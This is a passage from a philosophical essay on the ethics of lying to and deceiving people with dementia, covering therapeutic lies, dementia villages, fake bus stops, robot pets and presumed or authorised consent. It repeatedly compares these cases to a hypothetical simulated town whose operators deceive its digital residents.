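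Byers has a stronger point in the case of Garth, who asks where his husband is because he wants to know. He still cares about the answer even though his memory has failed, and a carer who treats his question only as a symptom of loneliness overlooks this. But caring about the answer doesn't mean he can remember it. If he has heard the truth twenty times and wept each time, telling him again respects his wish to know but satisfies it for an hour at most.

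People with failing memories themselves disagree about whether such lies are acceptable. *Telling a 'good or white lie'* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) reports on discussion groups in Ireland and Northern Ireland with 14 people who had memory problems and 18 unpaid carers. Some of those with memory problems said at first that lying was never acceptable, but during the discussion several came to accept a small lie to spare someone distress. One asked what good it did to make a woman suffer when "she'll forget all about it again".

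They thought a lie was never acceptable if the person was likely to realise that someone was lying to her. Some also said that the idea of carers lying to them made them feel more vulnerable and less in control. All of them were still well enough to live in the community and discuss the matter, so they were speaking partly about a future self who might feel differently. But the limit they set fits the incapacity justification well, since someone who can recognise a lie can usually take in some of the truth.

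### Whether a comforting falsehood is still a lie

Hughes wants to keep the rule against lying and still excuse carers in desperate situations, and so describes what they do as "conforming to the reality". Suppose a carer tells a man whose brother is dead, "He'll be here tomorrow." Hughes draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas to argue that what an act is depends partly on its intention and circumstances. The carer intends to comfort the man, so comforting him can be the object of the act. Hughes also uses J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which separates the words a person says from what the person does by saying them. Someone can use the same words to inform, promise or reassure, and in this case the carer is using them to reassure.

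But the carer's words reassure him only if he believes them, so she is still lying in the ordinary sense. The surgeon of 1955 also meant to comfort his patient, and could have redescribed his talk of an ulcer in the same way. If he lied, so did the carer, and any difference between them must come from the conditions under which she spoke.

Hughes does set strict conditions. The situation must be an emergency, other approaches must have failed, the purpose must be therapeutic, and the person must be unable to make the relevant judgement. Hughes also thinks the carer should feel some unease or guilt. These conditions can excuse a lie without anyone having to call it something else, and the carer's guilt makes more sense if they did lie. Hughes remembers a man who would certainly have needed an injection of a psychiatric drug if staff had not lied to him. Most people would prefer the lie to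 the injection, even if they called it a lie.

Dresser (2021) argues in *A Tangled Web* that benevolent deception can be justified, but that there are often "more respectful and less risky ways" to help people with dementia make sense of their lives. In effect, Dresser presumes that deception is unjustified unless the carer can show that the alternatives would not work.

*Truthfulness in dementia care*, an editorial by Byers, Matthews and Kennett (2021), describes one such alternative. A woman on a hospital ward was demanding to be let out. Gary Hodge, a mental health nurse, asked her a few questions and found that she had been a head teacher and wanted to know where the children were. He joined in with her world, and she was soon calmly teaching a class in the middle of the ward. Hodge denies that this was therapeutic lying. Whether it was deception at all depends on what he meant her to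 believe, but it was certainly better than telling her through a locked door that the children were on their way.

In practice, Carter, Hughes and Dresser disagree less than they seem to. All three would try something else before lying, and Byers, Matthews and Kennett report that every contributor to a journal issue on the subject, including Carter and Hughes, thought a lie must seem unavoidable, not merely convenient. Carter even begins by correcting Garth, and the UK's Mental Health Foundation similarly advises starting as near as possible to the whole truth.

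They differ over when to stop correcting the person. By Carter's test, the carers of the woman who had lost her husband and son could reasonably have stopped long before she learned to remember. That would have spared her many bad afternoons, but it might also have kept her from the mourning she eventually managed. Nobody could have known at the time which mattered more, so it makes sense for carers to recheck from time to time whether someone "can't retain it". Another reason to recheck, from Mills and colleagues, is that awareness can come and go in people with dementia.

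MacKenzie notes that it may no longer be possible to communicate the truth to some people with late dementia. The dispute over lying may then no longer apply, because a carer who says something soothing to a woman who no longer understands sentences can hardly be deceiving her.

### Residents who can take in the truth

The incapacity justification does not cover the simulated town, because its residents have ordinary adult abilities. If the operators told the baker the truth, he could decide that it made no difference to his work, or demand to speak to whoever was in charge. The amateur physicist could stop wasting evenings on altered readings. The news might hurt them badly, but they would remember it, so they would not suffer the shock of learning it again and could use it for the rest of their lives.

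The operators might say that the residents have a parallel subjectivity too, since they hold a consistent but mistaken picture of the world. *Respecting agency in dementia care* (Matthews and Kennett, 2021) quotes a description of people with dementia as needing facts that are "permanently unavailable to them" and making the best of what they still know. The residents are a little like this, but they lack the facts for a different reason. Garth's memory keeps him from knowing that his husband is dead, and his carers can do nothing about that. The baker doesn't know the truth about the town because the operators haven't told him. His mistake comes from the evidence he has been given, and his ability to correct it is intact.

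If the operators have never told any residents the truth, they have no evidence for claiming that it is too strange to absorb. Carter's carers, by contrast, correct Garth several times before they conclude that he cannot retain the answer. The operators' claim is not very plausible anyway, since plenty of ordinary adults have read arguments that we live in a simulation and carried on with their lives.

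Another difference is that a therapeutic lie answers a need the person is already expressing. Garth is asking for his husband, and the mother in a care home is frantic about a child at the school gate. The contented florist is not asking for anything. If she started lying awake over whether her world was real, she would have a need too, but she would be able to understand an honest answer.

A few residents might be exceptions. Suppose the town's retired postmistress develops dementia, learns about the simulation along with everyone else, and is terrified by it each morning as if for the first time. Her neighbours could reasonably stop mentioning it to her, but their reason for doing so would not apply to the other 9,999 residents.

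The justification may hold more widely for simpler digital minds. A digital mouse has no beliefs about simulation to correct, so its operators do not deceive it by saying nothing. A mind with the abilities of a three-year-old might be frightened if told it was simulated, without understanding what that meant. If it never develops further, its operators can treat it much as Jack treats his son. If it does, they will eventually lose this justification, as Jack would by the time his son was thirteen.

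### Incapacity by design

Unlike anyone in a care home, operators can decide what the people in their charge will be able to understand. They could give every resident a filter that erased, overnight, anything learned that day about the world being simulated. The baker would hear the truth on Monday, spend a miserable evening, and wake on Tuesday with his old belief and perhaps some gloom he could not explain. He would now be very like Garth, and telling him again would seem cruel.

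Telling the baker the truth may well be cruel while the filter is running. A junior technician who could talk to him but could not change the program would have a good reason to say nothing. The operators who installed the filter do not have that excuse. Similarly, if a man drugs his wife every evening so that she forgets what she has found out about his affair, a visiting nurse who knows nothing about the drug might be right to stop upsetting her. But the husband cannot use her forgetting as an excuse, because he can stop drugging her. By the same logic, the operators should remove the filter. Under Carter's ordering, they would have to try that before any lie, because it would let the baker deal with the truth himself.

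An older view of lying is too permissive. Hughes reports that the seventeenth-century jurist Grotius thought a lie wrongs people by infringing their freedom to judge, and so concluded that one cannot lie to infants or the insane, who lack that freedom. The modern philosopher Alan Donagan said something similar about people whose minds are impaired by age or illness. If this view were right, anyone who found honesty inconvenient could escape the duty to be honest by creating people who were unable to judge.

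The case is harder if the residents have had the filter from the beginning, because the operators have then taken nothing away from them. The operators might even quote Carter and say that respecting the residents means respecting them for the abilities they have, without complaining about the ones they lack. But Carter's account rests on a wider objection to relationships in which one side dominates or looks down on the other. By building people who can never find out who controls them, the operators have created the inequality themselves, whereas Garth's carers did not cause his dementia and are trying to treat him as an equal despite it.

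One test is whether the operators would have left out the ability to understand the truth even if they had no secret to keep. The digital mouse passes, because nobody made it ignorant of computing in order to deceive it. Its operators probably don't owe it an adult human's understanding, since that would arguably replace it with somebody else. The residents' filter fails the test because its only purpose is to keep the secret. They can already understand simulations, and removing the filter would let them remember one more fact without making them different people.

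Some cases would fall in between. Operators might give a mind a short memory only because memory was expensive, and then find that it could not remember the truth about its world. They could fairly rely on that limit for a while, as carers rely on facts they cannot change. Once memory became cheap, they would be choosing to keep the mind forgetful, and would need to justify that too.

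## When the surroundings deceive: dementia villages, false bus stops and robot pets

Garth's carers have to decide what to say to him, but a nursing home's designers can mislead its residents before anyone speaks, through the look of the building, the staff's clothes or a bus stop by the gate. This is the closest dementia care comes to the simulated town, whose residents also get their false belief mainly from their surroundings.

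### De Hogeweyk

De Hogeweyk, in Weesp near Amsterdam, opened in 2009 on the site of an ordinary nursing home. CNN called it a "dementia village" a few years later, and the name stuck. Its 188 residents all have advanced dementia. Costello, in *Does this extraordinary Dutch community hold the secret to a good life*, describes how staff group them by taste and habit into households of seven, so that people who like folk music and potatoes can live together. Residents can walk by themselves to the village's supermarket, pub, theatre and hairdresser. Renault, in *Model Village*, found it impossible to tell staff from visitors, because everyone wears ordinary clothes. A receptionist watches the only entrance, and most residents cannot leave alone.

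Many similar villages have followed. *Deception and Design* (Adams and Chivers, 2021) puts the number in the dozens. Norway has four. *Beyond attendance*, a study of group activities, describes a village with 156 residents that opened in British Columbia in July 2024.

Accounts differ about what the residents of De Hogeweyk believe and how far staff encourage those beliefs. *The Remarkable De Hogeweyk "Dementia Village"*, from Dementia Alliance International, reports that many residents do not know they live in a nursing home. The village's information officer told East Idaho News, for *Alzheimer's Disease*, that the director compared the place to a theatre, with normal life on stage and a nursing home behind the scenes. *Time travel as dementia care is spreading*, from The Conversation, describes a 1950s village where carers act as butchers and greengrocers. The founders deny this. In *The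 Hogeweyk village*, one of them, Jannette Spiering, told McVicar that the waiters and the supermarket manager really do those jobs, and that the village has no fake bus stop, although people always say it does.

Accounts differ even on whether residents pay at the supermarket. Renault reports that no money changes hands. Eloy van Hal, another founder, told Costello that residents pay, and that relatives can settle up later if someone has no cash. Business Insider's *Inside the Dutch 'dementia village' that offers beer, bingo, and top-notch healthcare* describes carers using an in-house currency and a handful of residents using real money. The writer Bruce Grierson tells of a resident who bought wine for two visiting researchers and paid with his handkerchief. The clerk bagged the bottle, which held real wine, and gave him the handkerchief back as change, presumably letting him think he had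 paid.

There is very little evidence on whether the village makes its residents better off. Van Hal told Renault that one in ten residents takes antipsychotic drugs, compared with one in four nursing home residents with dementia across the Netherlands. But this is not a controlled comparison, and van Hal is wary of using medication as the first response, so the difference may partly reflect what the village's doctors choose to prescribe. Lillekroken, Hessevaagbakke and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating new pathways*, cite a scoping review that found no studies on whether dementia villages improve residents' behaviour, abilities, cognition or quality of life. They also cite a Danish study suggesting that people with advanced dementia may not be able to benefit from much of what a village offers.

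### Whether a dementia village deceives its residents

Critics often compare De Hogeweyk to *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man who does not know that his home town is a set for a television show and his neighbours are actors. Adams and Chivers point out that Truman can have whatever he wants as long as he doesn't want to leave. They also contrast the village with ordinary fiction. A theatre audience knows about both the world on stage and the world outside, but Adams and Chivers argue that the residents of a dementia village "know only one world".

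Spiering replies that the people who make this comparison have never been to De Hogeweyk, and van Hal says that nobody who really visits talks about the film. But Pieter Sijpkes, whose sister lives there, told Adams and Chivers that he could not help thinking of it as he sat on the terrace with a glass of wine, though he said nobody there was following a script.

The founders have a better argument, which is that De Hogeweyk would still serve its residents if they all knew it was a nursing home. The supermarket would still sell them chocolate, the hairdresser would still cut their hair, and they could still sit by the fountain. Spiering recently met a woman with dementia on the waiting list who knew what sort of place it was and longed to move in, because she would no longer be lonely. If the village is good for its residents, that is probably mostly because it gives them company, fresh air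 and freedom to walk about, none of which depends on a false belief.

This does not answer the complaint about leaving. A resident who takes De Hogeweyk for an ordinary neighbourhood probably also thinks she can walk out of it. Spiering acknowledges that most residents cannot. She calls the village segregated, and says that a change in Dutch law now lets residents go out alone if a professional assessment finds that they can manage it. Some already do. Van Hal would like to unlock the entrance altogether, whereas the producers in *The Truman Show* try to stop Truman from leaving.

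Adams and Chivers also ask why people with dementia get these villages when people with psychosis, who may also lose touch with reality, do not. They suggest that doctors hope patients with psychosis will return to reality but have no such hope for patients with dementia. If so, even the designers of comforting surroundings rely on the residents' incapacity, since few people would build an imitation of the world for a patient who was likely to recover.

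### Period rooms and false bus stops

Other places try harder to recreate the past. The three Lantern homes in Ohio have interiors in the style of the 1940s and 1950s and ceilings that imitate the sky. *Dementia Villages* (WebUrbanist, 2018) says these would probably not fool most people into thinking they were outdoors. In 2023 the charity Age UK Wirral opened a village street at a day centre in north-west England, with a pub, a post office, a bakery and a record shop full of objects from the 1920s to the 1980s. Nothing is for sale, as the shops are there to prompt memories and conversation.

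For *Evaluating the Impact of the UK's First Day Center Dementia Village*, Readman, Collins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 clients and 11 staff at the village. Staff described clients becoming less withdrawn, and one staff member said clients kept smiling long after a walk in the village. One client under 65 found looking at old things dull after a couple of minutes. A staff member also said that, very rarely, a few clients mistake the cake shop for a real one, ask for a cake, and become confused and distressed. Staff then explain that the shop is only for reminiscing.

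The interviews are weak evidence of benefit because they come from one centre, whose managers helped run the study, and because the researchers excluded clients who lacked the capacity to consent. Those clients may well be the most likely to mistake the shops for real ones. Still, the one clear report of a false belief is also a report of distress, and a bakery that sold cakes would have pleased that customer without deceiving anyone.

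Reminiscence has not produced strong results elsewhere either. *Consequences from use of reminiscence* (2010), a randomised study in ten Danish nursing homes, found no significant difference in agitation or overall quality of life after a year. The homes that used reminiscence scored higher on one part of the quality of life scale at six months, but the difference had disappeared by twelve. In *"Reality" Ageism*, Morgan criticises American day centres built as 1950s towns, asking what happens when a client has a lucid moment and whose past the designers have recreated.

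A false bus stop depends on deception much more directly. Some residents of the Benrath Senior Centre in Düsseldorf slipped out to go to homes and jobs they no longer had, and staff sometimes had to call the police. According to in-Training, a local care association suggested a bus stop, and the centre persuaded the transit authority to put up an exact copy of a city stop outside. In SevenPonds' *Facilities create fake bus stops for patients with dementia*, the director, Richard Neureither, says that staff tell the person the bus is coming later and invite them in for coffee, and that five minutes later the person has forgotten about leaving. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia* (Lorey, 2019) describes other homes that put their stops in gardens or even hallways.

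The false bus stop at Benrath works only because residents believe a bus will come, and staff have to lie to get them back indoors. It can be justified only on the same grounds as a spoken therapeutic lie, that the person cannot retain the truth and gentler methods have failed. A resident who forgets within five minutes may well meet the first condition. The second is easier to neglect once the stop is there, because staff can use a permanent prop before they have asked why she wants to go home.

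Hughes would excuse some spoken lies in emergencies, but has also warned that dementia care can go too far when it becomes deliberately deceitful. Costello, who reports the warning, gives false bus stops as an example. Critics fear that such devices weaken whatever sense of reality a person still has, and upset her more if she realises that something is wrong. Neureither's account suggests that the stop is kinder than a locked door or a police search, but he runs the home, and he does not describe the residents who waited and were harder to distract.

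### Robot pets and Sparrow's argument

Paro, the robot animal that researchers have studied most, looks like a baby seal. It has artificial fur and sensors for touch and sound. It moves its head, flippers and tail, and makes seal-like noises. Nursing homes also use cheaper robot cats and dogs, and lifelike baby dolls.

Sparrow (2002) argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* that robot pets do lonely old people little good unless their owners are deluded about them. He was writing about AIBO, a robot dog that Sony marketed as having "real emotions and instincts". A living dog is good company partly because it has experiences of its own and can be fond of its owner. A robot has no experiences or affections, so its owner can get the same comfort only by believing, perhaps without admitting it, that it loves her back. Sparrow thinks we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately,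 and that the owner fails in this duty when she gives her affection to a machine. He thinks the makers do something worse if they design the robot to cause this mistake.

To support this, Sparrow imagines connecting our grandparents to a version of Nozick's experience machine. It gives them the experience of dances, lively parties and skiing while they lie in a drab room with hardly any visitors. Sparrow thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents were willing. Anyone who cares only about how happy the grandparents feel might as well give them drugs. In a later paper, *Robots in aged care* (2015), Sparrow again appeals to objective parts of a good life that a person can lack while feeling perfectly happy.

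One reply is that people can enjoy a robot without believing anything false about it. A Lancaster University page summarises a 2010 argument by Mark Coeckelbergh, in which he compares companion robots to children's dolls and teddy bears. In focus groups that Lazar (2016) ran with 41 older adults, some talked about "giving into the fiction" of a robot pet, which people can only do if they know it is a fiction. The philosopher Tamar Gendler's idea of an "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes, explains how this is possible. Someone standing on a glass floor may feel afraid even though she knows it will hold her. In the same way, a woman may feel soothed when she strokes a robot seal, even though she knows it is a machine.

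This is a good reply for people who can remember that the seal is a robot, but some cannot. In *'Are we deliberately deceiving patients?'*, the researcher Wei Qi Koh told AusDoc that people had thought robot pets were dead when the batteries ran out. Those people were not playing along with a fiction. The duty Sparrow describes, to see the world accurately, cannot apply to someone who is no longer able to do so, but his complaint against the makers and carers still applies.

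The trials do not show whether the benefit depends on delusion, or how large it is. The systematic review *Increasing efficiency and well-being* counted seven Paro studies with significant effects on wellbeing and two in which people needed less psychiatric medication. Many of the studies are very small. One in the meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* compared nine people given the seal with nine in a reading group. Another, with 17 people in each group, found no main effect on quality of life, although residents touched and talked to the seal more than they did a live dog.

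*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* was larger, covering 85 people in six facilities that used the seal once or three times a week for a month. The clearest gain was for the staff, who reported less burden with three sessions. The improvement in residents' own symptoms was small enough to be due to chance. Six facilities are too few to rule out differences between the homes as the cause, and none of them went without the seal.

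A ten-week study reviewed in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* counts slightly against Sparrow. People with less cognitive impairment and agitation gained more from Paro, and they were probably also the most likely to know that it was a robot. If the benefit came mostly from delusion, we would expect the opposite result. But the degree of impairment is only a rough guide to what someone believes about a toy seal, and agitated people may have gained less because they found it harder to sit with one.

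Carers have to deal with each person's reaction as it comes. INDUCT's *Best Practice Guidance* warns that some people ignore robot pets, become agitated, or grow jealous when they have to share one. Redmalm and colleagues add in *Robot Dilemmas* that correcting someone who thinks the robot is alive can seem to question her competence, so both lying and telling the truth can damage the relationship. A carer can often avoid the choice by saying how soft the fur is. This is harder with a baby doll if the woman holding it asks whether the baby has eaten.

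An AI imitation of a relative's voice or face would leave even less room for tact. Suppose the widower's care home had software that could answer the telephone as his wife and talk about their holidays. Unlike a robot seal, it would make false statements throughout the conversation, and he would cherish them because he thought they came from her. Carter, who allows some comforting untruths, will not let a carer impersonate Garth's dead husband, and it is hard to see why a machine should be allowed to. A message that a living daughter recorded for her father is different because she really is speaking to him, even if he thinks she is in the next room.

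### Surroundings built to mislead

Most things in the simulated town are like the supermarket at De Hogeweyk. The baker's oven bakes bread, and people would still buy the bread if they knew the town was simulated. The amateur physicist's altered readings are like the Düsseldorf bus stop, in that they are useful to the operators only because he believes them.

Whether other features are deceptive depends on why the operators add them. They might give the town a night sky because people like stars, and use a painted one because simulating a whole galaxy would take too much computation. They would have done the same for residents who knew the truth, so the sky allows a false belief but isn't meant to produce it. If they later add moons to a distant planet because the town's astronomy club has bought a better telescope and is growing suspicious, they are deceiving the club.

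The operators still bear some responsibility, even if their purpose is innocent. Sparrow argues that selling a robot pet may be wrong if its makers can foresee that owners will be deluded, even if the makers don't intend it. The operators could foresee with near certainty that 10,000 people would be wrong about their world. They could also correct the mistake far more easily than a toy company could correct its customers, because a notice in the library would be enough.

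*The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) summarises the conditions that the philosopher Andreas Matthias has proposed for deception by care robots. The deception should be in the patient's best interests, increase their autonomy, do no harm and be transparent. A robot seal can come close to meeting the last condition, contradictory as it sounds, if carers answer honestly whenever someone asks what the seal is. The town's painted sky might meet the same standard if the librarian also answered honestly, but she tells people that the world is not simulated.

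### One false detail or a false world

The bus stop is one false thing in a real street. A resident who waits there all afternoon has good evidence that no bus is coming, and if she cannot draw that conclusion, it is because of her dementia. At De Hogeweyk, a resident could be mistaken about the whole place, but families visit when they like, local people eat in the restaurant, and the neighbourhood votes there at elections. Any of these visitors might tell her where she is.

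Nobody comes into the simulated town from outside. Its residents can check the price of flour or the date of a wedding with one another, but they all got the same mistaken belief about the world from the same source. Only the physicist found something independent to check, and the operators then changed it. An operator's silence therefore leaves the residents far less chance of learning the truth than a care worker's silence about the nursing home does.

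Living in a false world is not always worse for someone than being wrong about one detail. If Chalmers is right, the baker is correct about his bread, his debts and his wife. A woman who mistakes a doll for her baby has fewer false beliefs about the universe than he does, but she is wrong about somebody she loves. Sparrow's argument also supports the baker, since Sparrow says it would no longer apply if a robot had a real personality. The grandparents in the machine dance with nobody, while the baker's friends are conscious and may really be fond of him. But his friends would be just as real if he knew the town was simulated.

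### A refuge or the only world

Yvonne van Amerongen, who helped to develop De Hogeweyk, says, "We protect our residents from the unsafe world", and adds that the outside world does not understand them. DVA, in *De Hogeweyk*, describes the village as "a world that a person with dementia can understand". Both defend the village as a refuge. The usual alternative was a locked ward, and the residents had lived outside for most of their lives, until traffic, bills and cooking became too much.

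The town's residents have never been in the outside world, so they have never found it confusing and did not come to the town to escape it. The operators might say that the outside world would be hard on them, and perhaps it would, but telling the baker about it would not force him to live there. He could read the notice in the library and go back to his oven. Even at De Hogeweyk, the refuge does not depend on ignorance, as the woman on the waiting list shows.

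Having only one world helps the operators in one way, because the baker's shop is the only one he has ever owned and so isn't a substitute for anything. The Lantern's 1940s interiors, by contrast, imitate something its residents once had and lost. But the town has to supply the baker's whole life, while the average stay at De Hogeweyk is about two years at the end of a long one. Unlike De Hogeweyk's residents, who usually have children who know what they were like, the baker has no earlier life and no relative outside the town who could speak for him.

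The refuge argument could apply to a digital mind with a different history. Suppose a man with early dementia has his brain scanned and emulated, finds the outside world unbearable as his memory gets worse, and moves into a simulated village that he can manage. The operators could fairly tell his family that the village protects him, but if he then married a woman who was created there and had a good memory, they could not fairly claim that it protects her.

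## Consent that is presumed or given in advance

A carer can also defend a lie by saying that the person would have agreed to it had it been possible to ask, which philosophers call hypothetical consent. This defence depends on what the person wants, not on his memory, so it could in principle excuse a lie to someone who would understand and remember the truth. That makes it more promising for the simulated town's operators than the argument from incapacity.

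### MacKenzie on presuming consent

MacKenzie uses hypothetical consent to defend relatives who lie to people with dementia. She starts from contractualism, a moral theory on which we treat people properly when we respect what they can legitimately expect of us. These expectations depend on the relationship. For example, MacKenzie's mother owes her more support than a stranger does and may interfere more in her life, although some parts of it are off limits even to her mother.

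Whether someone can presume your consent to being deceived depends partly on their relationship to you. When MacKenzie has a writing deadline, her partner may deceive her into thinking that the furnace still works, because he knows she doesn't want to hear about minor household crises until she has finished. A stranger can presume much less. He can assume that you want to stay alive, and may lie to save your life, but he doesn't know how you would weigh the truth against your peace of mind. MacKenzie thinks something would be wrong with his lying to spare your feelings even if he did know, because he has no standing to speak for you. Her partner has both the knowledge and the standing, since they regularly act for each other without asking, as when one accepts an invitation for both.

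Bok thought that hypothetical consent could justify very little deception, because it is often unclear whether the person would have agreed. MacKenzie accepts this uncertainty but sets a lower standard. If a relative has good reason to believe that the person would have agreed, the lie may be permissible even if the person would in fact have refused.

This standard is reasonable in the furnace case. If MacKenzie's partner has misjudged her, she will find out within days and tell him, and couples learn from such corrections what they may presume. The widower cannot correct anybody, so if he would have hated staff telling him that his wife was at her sister's, they may repeat the mistake every afternoon until he dies. Carers therefore need better evidence than healthy partners do, which brings the standard for dementia closer to Bok's.

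MacKenzie adds some safeguards. Carers should not presume consent while the person can still give or refuse it, and families can keep talking about which deceptions are acceptable. Once the person can no longer say what she wants, carers should consider both who she was and who she is now. MacKenzie suggests that family talks might reveal, for example, that someone with dementia doesn't mind little white lies but is unnerved at the idea of lies about significant events in her life. The death of a wife is among the most significant, so this example is awkward for the widower's care worker.

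The care worker faces another difficulty because she is paid to look after the widower. MacKenzie thinks professionals can presume consent only to a narrow range of deceptions, because they lack the relationship that lets a relative speak for someone. On this view, they should tell the family which deceptions they are using and seek the family's consent. So the care worker should ask his daughter before inventing a visit to a sister, unless she can justify the lie in some other way.

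Relatives may also deceive to protect themselves, a reason professionals mostly lack. An exhausted daughter may tell her mother "Dad's just popped out to grab some milk" partly to spare herself another terrible afternoon. MacKenzie thinks this can be legitimate, because people who love each other have a stake in each other's health, and a mother who still cares about her daughter would not want her to collapse. That is plausible when the daughter is close to collapse, but she could also use this argument to treat her own convenience as her mother's wish, and her mother is in no position to object.

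### How well relatives know what someone would want

Researchers have often tested whether relatives can predict a patient's choices about medical treatment. They describe an imaginary illness, ask the patient which treatments she would want, and ask the relative to guess her answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives. The representatives were right 68 per cent of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Representatives did no better if the patient had picked them or if they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

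Newer research on dementia has found similar but more varied results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy of predictions ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. Some of the studies it reviewed found that detailed conversations improved accuracy. Others found that talking mainly makes people less likely to say they don't know what their partner wants, as did *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, so people may become surer without becoming more accurate. In a study of only 14 pairs, every relative who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. Relatives may sometimes guess wrongly because they cannot picture the situation.

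These studies asked about treatments such as feeding tubes and resuscitation. Relatives may know more about a person's attitude to white lies, having lived with it for decades. One carer in the discussion groups held by Casey and colleagues said that the woman she looked after would accept hearing that an absent brother was working, but not that he was enjoying himself. A carer could know in this much detail which lie the woman will believe without knowing whether she would have agreed to any lie at all.

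MacKenzie responds to the evidence on prediction by arguing that a relative's choice can reflect a person's values even when that person would have chosen differently. A 2009 study of 267 pairs, also covered in the review by Clayton and colleagues, counts against this. Relatives of people with cognitive impairment were generally right about which values mattered to the person, but on 16 of 24 items they underestimated how much those values mattered. The widower presumably valued both honesty and peace of mind. His daughter can know this and still make the wrong decision about the lie, because the decision depends on how much he valued each.

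Many relatives may decide to lie without presuming consent. Barron, Hodel and Miron (2023) gave young adults who had a relative with dementia short stories about hiding medicine in food, stopping someone from driving by saying the car was at the garage, and avoiding telling a woman in a nursing home that she would not be going home. The participants' most common reasons concerned the welfare of the person with dementia, and these reasons predicted a decision to lie. Concern for other people, such as nursing staff, also influenced decisions to lie. Participants who thought more about general principles, or about damage to their relationship, were more inclined to think lying was wrong.

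None of these four kinds of reason involves whether the grandmother would have agreed. The participants were young and were responding to stories, so people who care for a parent every day might reason differently. But a relative who lies to make someone feel better is relying on her own judgement of what is good for that person. She can't claim hypothetical consent afterwards merely because the lie worked.

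### What people with dementia accept

Day, James and colleagues (2011) took the more direct approach of asking people with dementia themselves. For *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, they interviewed a group individually, developed a theory from what the participants said, and interviewed them again to refine it. The participants accepted lies told in the person's best interest, and considered whether the person would be aware of the lie and why the carer was telling it. According to Casey and colleagues' summary of the findings, they did not accept lies that caused distress or devalued the person.

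These participants accepted lies told in a person's "best interest", but their other conditions mean that relieving distress is not enough to justify a lie. A woman who realises that her daughter is humouring her may feel foolish as well as upset, and she may resent a lie told to get her out of the way even if it also calms her. Lorey notes that care staff and psychologists have taken much the same position as people with dementia. They generally have reservations about lying but are willing to accept it for someone's safety or to prevent distress.

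The people with memory problems whom Casey and colleagues interviewed also thought that a carer must know the person well and should consult the family if the person can no longer decide. One interviewee said they would want to hear about a death "at the stage that I'm at". This answer is useful to a carer because it limits the wish for the truth to the present and suggests that the wish might change later. But it should not be read as permission to lie once the illness has advanced, since the speaker did not say that.

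### Authorised deception

Placebo researchers have found a way to ask volunteers for permission to deceive them without revealing what the deception is. They need permission more than carers do, because they deceive volunteers for the sake of science and cannot claim to do it for the volunteers' own good.

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) discusses the balanced placebo design, which separates what a drug does from what people expect it to do. Researchers give some volunteers the drug and others a placebo. Within each group, they tell some people they are getting the drug and others they are getting the placebo, so they lie to two of the resulting four groups. An ordinary placebo-controlled trial doesn't involve a lie, because everybody knows they might get either, and the researchers don't know who has which.

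Psychologists who deceive volunteers usually tell them afterwards. Miller and colleagues think this can reduce the harm but cannot cancel the wrong, just as paying damages does not cancel the violation of someone's rights. They recommend authorised deception, in which researchers warn people before they sign up. Their suggested consent form says that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". It adds that the researchers will explain everything at the end, and that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately. Volunteers know that they will be deceived, but not how, and can refuse to take part.

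The warning might make people suspicious and spoil the experiment. Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested this on 40 healthy volunteers, mostly students. They told everyone that the study was testing a painkilling cream called Alevocaine, which was really a moisturiser, and gave half of them the warning. They then applied painful heat to each person's arm. At first they secretly used less heat where they had put the Alevocaine, so that it seemed to work. Finally they applied the same heat under the Alevocaine and an ordinary cream, and asked people to rate the pain from 0 to 10.

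Volunteers who had the warning rated the pain 1.05 points lower under the fake painkiller, compared with 1.40 points lower for those who did not, a difference well within what chance could produce. The warning evidently did not abolish the placebo effect, but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction. Nine people with the warning and seven without it wondered whether Alevocaine was a real drug. Students may well expect psychologists to trick them regardless of what the consent form says.

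No one in either group refused to take part. Most of those who read the warning said it made them curious, although 30 per cent also felt anxious. Miller and colleagues had already argued that if such warnings put people off, this would show that potential recruits did not want to be deceived, so researchers could hardly use it as a reason to leave the warning out.

Afterwards Martin and Katz asked both groups about the warning. Of the 20 people who had been warned, 19 were content to have had the warning, including 13 who clearly preferred it. Of the 20 who had not been warned, 17 said they would not have preferred a warning. So most people in each group were happy with what had happened to them. Martin and Katz suggest that some had no strong feelings about the warning, or that people who had just learned of the deception played down their annoyance to save face. Either way, people's approval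 afterwards is poor evidence that they would have agreed beforehand.

Patients might react less calmly than students, because they depend on their doctors and expect them to be truthful. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment on 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome, run by their usual gastroenterologist. The women were told that the researchers were testing four drugs, but there were only two forms of one drug and two placebos. Miller and colleagues think that even with a proper warning, someone other than the women's own doctor should have carried out the procedure.

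### Permission before the illness advances

Someone with early dementia could authorise deception too. The widower might have told his daughter, "If I keep asking for your mother after she's gone, remind me a few times. If it doesn't stick, say she's out." His daughter would then not have to guess what he wanted, and the care worker would have an instruction to follow. MacKenzie recommends ongoing conversations of this general kind.

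Few families are likely to have anything so clear in writing. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, most people never write an advance directive, a document setting out the medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Even those who do may not foresee the choice that arises. Lying is at least easier to discuss than treatments such as ventilation, because everyone has experience of it.

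Authorisation works less well in dementia care than in the laboratory, where a volunteer can leave at any time and learns the truth at the end. The widower will forget that he gave permission and cannot explicitly withdraw it. But he can still show that the lie isn't helping, by waiting at the door in his coat or accusing staff of hiding his wife. When he does, staff should stop relying on his permission.

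He might instead have said, "Never lie to me about your mother." His daughter could not then claim that he would have consented. If the news later made him weep every day, she might still justify a lie by arguing that he could no longer use the truth, but she would be acting against his stated wish and should admit it.

### Operators who know the residents' minds

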